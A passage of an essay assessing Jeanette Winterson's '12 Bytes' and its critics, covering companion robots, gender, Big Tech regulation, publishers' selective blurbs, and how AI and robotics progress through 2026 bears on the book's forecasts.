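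In "My Bear Can Talk", however, Winterson defends close relationships with machines. The bear is a child's teddy, and she sees no reason why adults shouldn't have a similar bond with a robot that can answer them. She looks forward to helper robots and robot pets, and says that even a close relationship with an AI doll "is not odd" once people are used to mixing real and virtual worlds. In a passage that Salvo quotes, though, she writes that people will get used to living with robots, "but lovedolls are something else."

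Refusal can't be what separates them, because teddy bears and helper robots never refuse either. Winterson sees the problem. After describing the appeal of a clever, thoughtful, cheap assistant that is always on duty, she adds, in lines that Koning quotes: "That used to be called a wife. But then feminism spoiled the party."

A better principle would be that a machine should not imitate a group of real people in order to offer their obedience. This would exclude Harmony, which imitates women and could teach its owner to expect obedience from them, but would allow a talking bear. DeFalco partly supports this reading in *What do sex robots want?*, arguing that sex robots' designers work so hard to imitate human life that they deny whatever is more than human in the machine. The principle fits Winterson's hope for minds unlike ours, and it allows attachment to machines while condemning certain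 designs. But it would also rule out some of the helpers she welcomes, such as a care robot with a woman's face and a servant's manners. Winterson never states such a rule, and without one her distinction rests largely on disgust, even if that disgust is reasonable.

The technology blogger Eden, in *Book Review*, thinks Winterson overlooks women as customers. Winterson writes that women could buy "boybots" but don't seem interested, possibly because a woman who uses a vibrator isn't looking for a substitute relationship. Eden agrees about the robots but objects that she ignores romance scams, which target lonely women, and women's one-sided attachments to virtual characters. AI could make both worse, he argues.

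Eden's argument is stronger here. In a 2025 survey by the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University, 31% of young American men and 23% of young American women said they had chatted with an AI boyfriend or girlfriend. Many women are at least curious about a text-based partner, even if they may not want a silicone one. It's odd that Winterson missed this, since she argues elsewhere that relationships do not need bodies. Her own account of Big Tech would have helped her, because the owner of a companion app can profit from a user's loneliness and collects what she confides as data.

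### A machine with no gender

In "Fuck the Binary", Winterson argues that AI copies the gender bias of its makers but could also become "a portal into a value-free gender and race experience", a phrase Thomas-Corr quotes. She reconciles these claims by separating the machine from how people use it. A program has no sex, so a society that lived with programs might stop treating male and female as the basic division among minds. Whether that happens depends on what she calls the "dominant narrative". "Humans are narrative," she writes, meaning that neither nature nor upbringing fixes what people are, and that they can change the story. She warns that AI could easily become a disaster if they don't.

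She is less careful in her 2022 TED talk, where she says that AI "is not interested in men being superior to women". AI has no gender, but it can still be biased against women, just as an old encyclopaedia can be full of contempt for them. Amazon's program, for example, favoured men.

Winterson had seen this years earlier in her novel *The Stone Gods*. Devanny points out that its robot, Spike, calls gender "a human concept". But Spike's lack of a natural gender does not protect her. Her makers have given her the looks of a film star, and the male astronauts use her for sex, though she is the most advanced member of the crew. If the essay and the novel are both right, people must largely give up the gender binary before AI can help them escape it. AI might still prompt them to think about it, and Winterson told Cripps that deciding whether to give robots a gender was "a very good opportunity"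 to do so.

### Cooperation, rules and love

Winterson's general remedy is cooperation instead of competition. In the Factory International essay she complains that people think of themselves as "hostile chimps and not community-minded bonobos", and traces conflict under capitalism to the Industrial Revolution. She worries that people who reward domination will teach it to their machines. Publishers Weekly quotes her more practical demand for more women, more people of colour and more people from the humanities developing AI. She also wants fairer rules for business. Koning says that Winterson covers the history from early workers' rights to Big Tech's profits during Covid-19, and concludes that companies should be forced to behave more responsibly. Winterson offers principles for the new economy, along with as many questions as answers.

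Winterson also wants to protect people's inner lives, which is partly why surveillance bothers her so much. She told the Irish Times that art carries "the agenda of the human heart", and that without it "we might as well be machines". The comparison is surprising from someone who expects so much of machines, but it explains her last remedy. If intelligence means calculation, computers are already far ahead, so she wants love, which people have long dismissed as women's work, to count as a measure of intelligence too. *Ruminating on a Big Tech AI dominated world*, a review in The Armidale Express, quotes her line "Love is the totality", which reminds the reviewer of the Beatles.

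Winterson told CCCB Lab that the creature in *Frankenstein* becomes a murderer because his maker abandons him and denies him love, education and even a name. On this reading, love includes taking responsibility for what one has made. That is a demanding and useful standard for a technology company, but it doesn't include a way to enforce it.

### Whose hearts?

After describing how companies nudge users into becoming "digital drug addicts", Winterson concludes that "the evil is in our hearts". Keane finds this unconvincing. He thinks citizens should fear an economic system in which states back companies that make their money by harvesting data. He also calls "humans" an empty word here, because he argues that powerful states and firms like Google and Alibaba decide how AI develops.

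Greed, like other faults, matters more in powerful people, even if Winterson could reply that it is older than Google and that millions of people happily signed up. A greedy user can waste an evening online, while the owner of a platform can design it to waste the evenings of a billion people. *12 Bytes* has plenty of evidence of this effect of power in its chapters on factories and data.

Keane finds little in the book about who should legitimately decide how AI is used. Winterson writes that "accountability matters", but she is vague about how to achieve it. He would put the ownership and taxation of automated machines on the public agenda, along with corporate tax evasion, shorter working hours and a basic income. He is also surprised that she doesn't discuss the arms race in battlefield robots, and cites Habsora, an AI system that the Israeli army has used to choose targets in Gaza. The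 omission is strange because weapons would have been an obvious example of the book's view that the danger lies in people.

Keane also challenges the other half of Winterson's formula. The media theorist Marshall McLuhan argued that a medium is never a neutral tool, because it changes the people who use it, and Keane thinks smartphones have changed our sense of time and place in this way. If he is right, we have something to fear from technology even when nobody misuses it.

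Allington is more sympathetic. His simpler question is how we cooperate, and the only answer he finds in the book is programming AI to be compassionate "and hoping that it complies". Winterson trusts stories to change reality. Allington agrees that they can, but adds that Mark Zuckerberg tells powerful stories too.

Allington compares *12 Bytes* with Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, which follows the supply chains, labour conditions and systems of classification behind AI, and argues that the technology is built mainly to benefit the states and corporations it serves. Crawford gives reformers particular mines, contracts and employers to look at, whereas Winterson mostly offers attitudes to change. Allington thinks the two books complement each other and could be bound in one volume, and he notes that Crawford also warns against despair.

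Stubbings comes closest to answering Keane on Winterson's behalf. She reads the book as showing that without the political will to pass fair laws for AI, people will repeat the mistakes of the past. History supports her, since mill owners stopped employing small children because of the law rather than out of love. The Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and created inspectors to check compliance. Winterson's best example therefore supports legislation more clearly than her talk of hearts does, though Keane is right that she says little about who should write the laws or enforce them.

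Some of that legislation now exists. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned several practices close to those Winterson feared, including some kinds of social scoring and the indiscriminate scraping of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

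## What reviewers made of the book and its optimism

Most reviewers enjoyed *12 Bytes*, including several who were not convinced by it. Steven Poole (2021), in *The AI future looks positively rosy*, found it very funny. The novelist Joanna Kavenna, in *Wittgenstein for Robots*, also liked it, as did Laura Spinney in the Guardian, Stephanie Merritt in the Observer and Laura Grace Simpkins in New Scientist. The table gives the main verdicts from 2021 to 2025. An asterisk marks a verdict taken from publishers' advertising, which seldom includes reservations.

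| Reviewer | Outlet and date | Verdict | Chief reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinney* | Guardian, 2021 | Thought-provoking, necessary, sometimes very funny | No scenario that others had not already imagined |
| Merritt* | Observer, 2021 | No more engaging place for a non-scientist to start | – |
| Poole | Spectator, 7 August 2021 | Very funny, and richer than the usual dystopias | A few quibbles, including a wrong date |
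| Thomas-Corr | New Statesman, 18 August 2021 | Never boring, but unconvincing | Falls for the hype about AGI |
| Kavenna* | Literary Review, 2021 | Agile, varied and idiosyncratic | – |
| Simpkins* | New Scientist, 2021 | Unusual, entertaining and imaginative | – |
| Kirkus | 22 July 2021 | Vigorous, witty and erudite | None |
| Publishers Weekly | 12 August 2021 | Accessible and full of insight | Too many strings of questions |
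| Stubbings | Australian Book Review, October 2021 | A perfect guide to the near future | Doubts that people are ready for it |
| Allington | Sydney Review of Books | Playful, serious speculation | Its optimism is "a very big ask" |
| Eden | His blog, January 2023 | Average, but a fair starting point | Little rigour and few new insights |
| Keane | Lecture in Castellón, Spain, 17 October 2025 | Fresh, with a compelling overall point | Too forgiving of AI, and silent on its practical limits |

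### What the publishers left out

Penguin quotes Thomas-Corr, one of the book's harshest critics, as saying that Winterson "is always passionate and provocative", which on its own makes Thomas-Corr sound like an admirer. The words come from the end of a sentence in her New Statesman review that begins by calling Winterson "brash, didactic and hectoring", and they describe Winterson in general, not *12 Bytes*. The review goes on to call Winterson's optimism naive and says "it is hard to trust her".

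The quotations for the American edition, on Barnes & Noble's *Praise for 12 Bytes*, have similar gaps. In the Publishers Weekly quotation, three dots replace the magazine's only complaint, that Winterson often ends sections with an overwhelming number of questions. Spinney's sentence is cut off just before a "but". Lauren Elkin (2021), in the online weekly Air Mail, called the essays "inquiring", but the page has "inspiring". She also wrote that books like this one are necessary if AI is going to benefit society as a whole and not just a few people, but the quotation ends at "necessary".

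Penguin also attributes the words "Refreshingly optimistic" to Poole in the Guardian. He may have written them there, but they are not in his Spectator review, which is less committal about whether readers should share Winterson's hopes. Keane lists "hugely entertaining" among earlier reviewers' compliments, but on Penguin's page the phrase is from the publisher's own description of the book.

### An optimist with conditions

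Kirkus calls Winterson "optimistic and hopeful", and Stubbings writes of her "fundamental optimism". Much of what Winterson says supports them. She is "sure" that humans will merge with the AI they are creating, and she predicts that transhumanism "will be the new mixed race". Thomas-Corr goes further and says that when Winterson's occasional scepticism fades, *12 Bytes* "reads like an evangelist sermon" telling people to surrender to a higher power.

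Koning draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same material on religion. She finds Winterson far more critical of "the Church of Big Tech" than of any traditional religion, and quotes her warning that people could create a god in their own image, "warlike, needy, controlling". The text supports both readings, because Winterson describes two gods. One is the machine people are likely to build if they stay as they are, and the other is the wiser machine she hopes for. She describes both much better than she explains how anyone would build the second and avoid the first.

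Winterson's optimism is more cautious than the word "sermon" suggests, because she attaches conditions to it. Elkin lists accountability, oversight and legislation, and adds, with an expletive, that Big Tech should pay its taxes. Winterson also worries, in a line Stubbings quotes, that changing human biology "will not, by itself, transform us".

The Armidale Express notes that Winterson remains an optimist provided people can stop being violent, greedy, racist and sexist, which it calls a "big if". Stubbings asks whether humans have the emotional intelligence and moral seriousness to take the next step. Winterson seems hopeful that they do, but Stubbings, having watched the world's slow response to Covid-19 and the climate crisis, is "far less confident".

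The argument is also circular. According to Elkin, Winterson expects AGI to turn people towards ways of ending suffering, and thinks it may take "a different life-form" to save humans from their own extremism. But people have to become less greedy and extreme before AI can be trusted to turn out well. Winterson could escape this circularity if the improvement came in small steps, with better laws leading to better machines and better machines making further reform easier. Her demands about tax and oversight would be sensible first steps, since a government can impose them on greedy people.

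Allington thinks Winterson's optimism comes less from the evidence than from choice. AI is not going away, so she adopts a positive stance, which he calls "both a call to action and a form of defense". Thomas-Corr seems to have noticed much the same thing and disliked it, since she finds the optimism "performative and insincere". Allington is more generous, and wants to believe in the optimism but can't quite do so.

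If the optimism is only a stance, it is unfair to ask Winterson to prove it, because people often have to act hopefully without knowing that they will succeed. But she also makes forecasts with dates, such as the "gradual dissolution" of *Homo sapiens* starting in the 2020s, and those need evidence. Poole defends her differently, joking that it is hard to imagine how AI could be worse than us. But a machine with ordinary human faults could be worse because it is faster and more powerful.

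### Old stories and one wrong radio

Spinney's complaint that others had already imagined every scenario in the book was common. Eden thought the essays read like casual blog posts or hasty pieces for a Sunday supplement. He already knew that algorithms leave people in filter bubbles, and that people at many Silicon Valley companies are trying to build a machine to tidy up after them as their mothers did. Thomas-Corr thought the history of women in computing was familiar by 2021, and disliked the book's teaching tone, which she compared to that of the children's series *Horrible Histories*.

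Fantasy Literature's reviewer, Bill, began with the same objection. After two essays, he feared that *12 Bytes* offered little in subject matter, style or depth. He changed his mind about halfway through "He Ain't Heavy, He's My Buddha", when Winterson stopped skimming over large ideas and began to explore them in depth. He thought "Coal-Fired Vampire" was fantastic and that the book mostly stayed at that level. The subjects of the later essays were often familiar too, but he liked what she did with them and recommended the book.

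Poole quotes a passage about a quantum computer, the IBM Q System One, that shows Winterson's method most clearly. The machine sits "like a reclusive rock star" inside a nine-foot cube of black glass, behind doors weighing 700 pounds. Winterson compares it to a god in a temple that only priests in special clothes may enter. The facts about the computer were already public, but the comparison makes them seem strange again. Poole calls her method "a kind of comparative mythology". Koning, who had read many books about AI, knew of no other that combined it with philosophy in this way.

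The complaint about the book's lack of novelty is fair, but it matters less for a book aimed at people who think they are not interested in AI. Eden recommends it to readers new to the ethics of the subject. His objection that it rarely goes below the surface is stronger, because beginners need depth too. They also need accurate facts, because they are the least able to spot a mistake.

Poole found a factual error. Winterson says the first mass-produced transistor radio was the Sony TR-63, in 1957, but it was the Regency TR-1, which an American company launched in 1954. The error does little damage to her comparison, which Stubbings repeats, between the first portable radio, with six transistors, and the iPhone 12, with 11.8 billion. The Sony had six transistors and the Regency only four, so correcting the error makes the growth larger.

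The doubtful claim that Meta spends 1% of its revenue on wages is more serious, because it bears on who profits from users' data. Keane repeats it without question. He makes a film error of his own, placing the robot Ava in Spike Jonze's *Her* instead of Alex Garland's *Ex Machina*.

### The charge of hype

Thomas-Corr makes the most serious criticism of the book in 2021, that Winterson has "fallen for and colluded with the hype". She thinks Winterson blurs the distinction between existing AI, a "relatively mundane combination" of large data sets and machine learning, and an AGI that people may never manage to build. Kavenna also stresses that existing systems were modest, describing AI as largely a matter of "mimicking and modelling".

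The charge that Winterson blurs AI and AGI holds as a criticism of her reasoning, though "blurs" isn't quite the right word. She writes that "AI, at present, is a tool", in a line quoted by Devanny, and presents AGI as still to come, but she doesn't explain how one leads to the other. In Thomas-Corr's summary, she goes from targeted advertising, chatbots and "empathetic fridges" to machines that set their own goals, and simply asserts that the step will happen.

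Thomas-Corr greatly underestimated the technology. The mundane combination of machine learning and huge quantities of data has produced the AI systems of 2026 that write software, do research mathematics and control robots. Winterson was right about the direction of AI, but she did not show why.

Thomas-Corr also said that most credible commentators thought AGI was decades away, if possible at all. She cited optics researcher Janelle Shane's view that the AI of the time was closer in brainpower to an earthworm than to a human, and added that even the smartest computers excelled only at a narrow range of tasks.

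One measure of the change comes from a November 2026 report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. By November 2026, it had reached up to 27 hours for public models on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

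The earthworm comparison and the claim that AI can do only a narrow selection of tasks are therefore out of date. The forecast that AGI is "decades" away is harder to settle. METR's tasks are mostly software, and its measure requires models to succeed only half the time, while AGI means learning and understanding across every kind of task. But the forecast now looks much less safe than it did in 2021. Thomas-Corr's remark that nobody knows how to create consciousness is still true, though it is a stronger objection to Winterson's talk of a new life-form than to AGI.

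### Proofs and clumsy hands

Keane renewed the attack in October 2025, when it was much harder to justify. He called it "plain nonsense" for OpenAI's Sam Altman to say that AI would soon "discover new knowledge". He said the same of a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that within a year AI tools would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Following Emily Bender, Keane regards language models as "stochastic parrots", which string words together by probability without understanding them.

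Seven months later, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat surface. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible count grows only slightly faster than *n*, and is at most *n* to a power that approaches 1 as *n* increases. The disproof shows that there are arbitrarily large sets of points for which the count exceeds *n* to a fixed power greater than 1. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof.

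A program that only repeats existing text can't produce a proof that nobody has written. Altman was right, and Keane was wrong about what such systems could discover. Keane may still be right that there is no mind behind the text, but that no longer tells us much about what the software can discover. A result in geometry cannot settle Amodei's forecast, which is much broader.

Keane's criticism is stronger on robots. He complains that Winterson ignores the practical barriers to AI, above all Moravec's paradox, the observation that abstract reasoning is easier for machines than perception and movement. Hans Moravec argued that animals have evolved to see and move over hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are highly refined and feel effortless, whereas abstract thought is recent and feels hard. Keane's example is Pepper, a Japanese robot whose makers said it could read human emotions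 and have its own. The first batch sold out within a minute, but Pepper could do neither, and according to Keane it was off the market by 2020.

Moravec, whom Keane cites against Winterson, shared many of her hopes and did not regard the paradox as a permanent limit. In *Mind Children* (1988), the book in which he described the paradox, he expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years and imagined a robot surgeon transferring a person's mind to a computer.

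Robots have improved quickly since Keane's lecture. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer admits he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had assumed that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but robots learned to do both from video demonstrations. General-purpose language models have also proved useful. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes an OpenAI employee who connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. By the fifth version, the painting was very good.

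Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave a more practical demonstration in *HomeBody*, connecting the same model to a humanoid robot in a kitchen it had no earlier data about. The robot gathered the coffee bags, threw out cartons that had gone off and fetched medicine that was out of view when the task began. The model chose the actions and their order, but it used ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers.

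That division of labour is important. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot. In October 2026, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported similar results from the RoboColiseum contest. In simulation, four leading models beat specialised robot software at following instructions and judging space, but lost to it at complex actions such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the testers told it to use the handle.

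In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis measured the gap by giving models control of a simulated humanoid for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice runs per task and then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, keeping only the notes and code it had written. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Moravec was right about which skills come more easily to machines, but the harder ones are no longer out of reach. Winterson's machine chats while making cheese on toast, and making the toast is still harder for a machine than chatting.

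### The companies in her own examples

Thomas-Corr's remaining objection is that Winterson gives enough examples of technology firms behaving "greedily, unethically and dimly" to cast serious doubt on her own hopes. Better machines would not answer this objection. The Armidale Express also says the book's account of Big Tech "doesn't quite compute" with its ending, in which love and a Buddhist machine come to the rescue. It notes that Winterson herself asks what faster devices are for if people use them to spread misinformation more quickly and watch trivia.

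This objection is stronger now than it was in 2021, because the technology is more powerful and a few companies still control the best of it. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was an internal OpenAI model, so the company decided who could use it and for what. Thomas-Corr reports Winterson's hope that AI might help curb greedy consumerism, but Winterson never explains why a company that profits from that consumerism would build such a machine or let anyone else use it.
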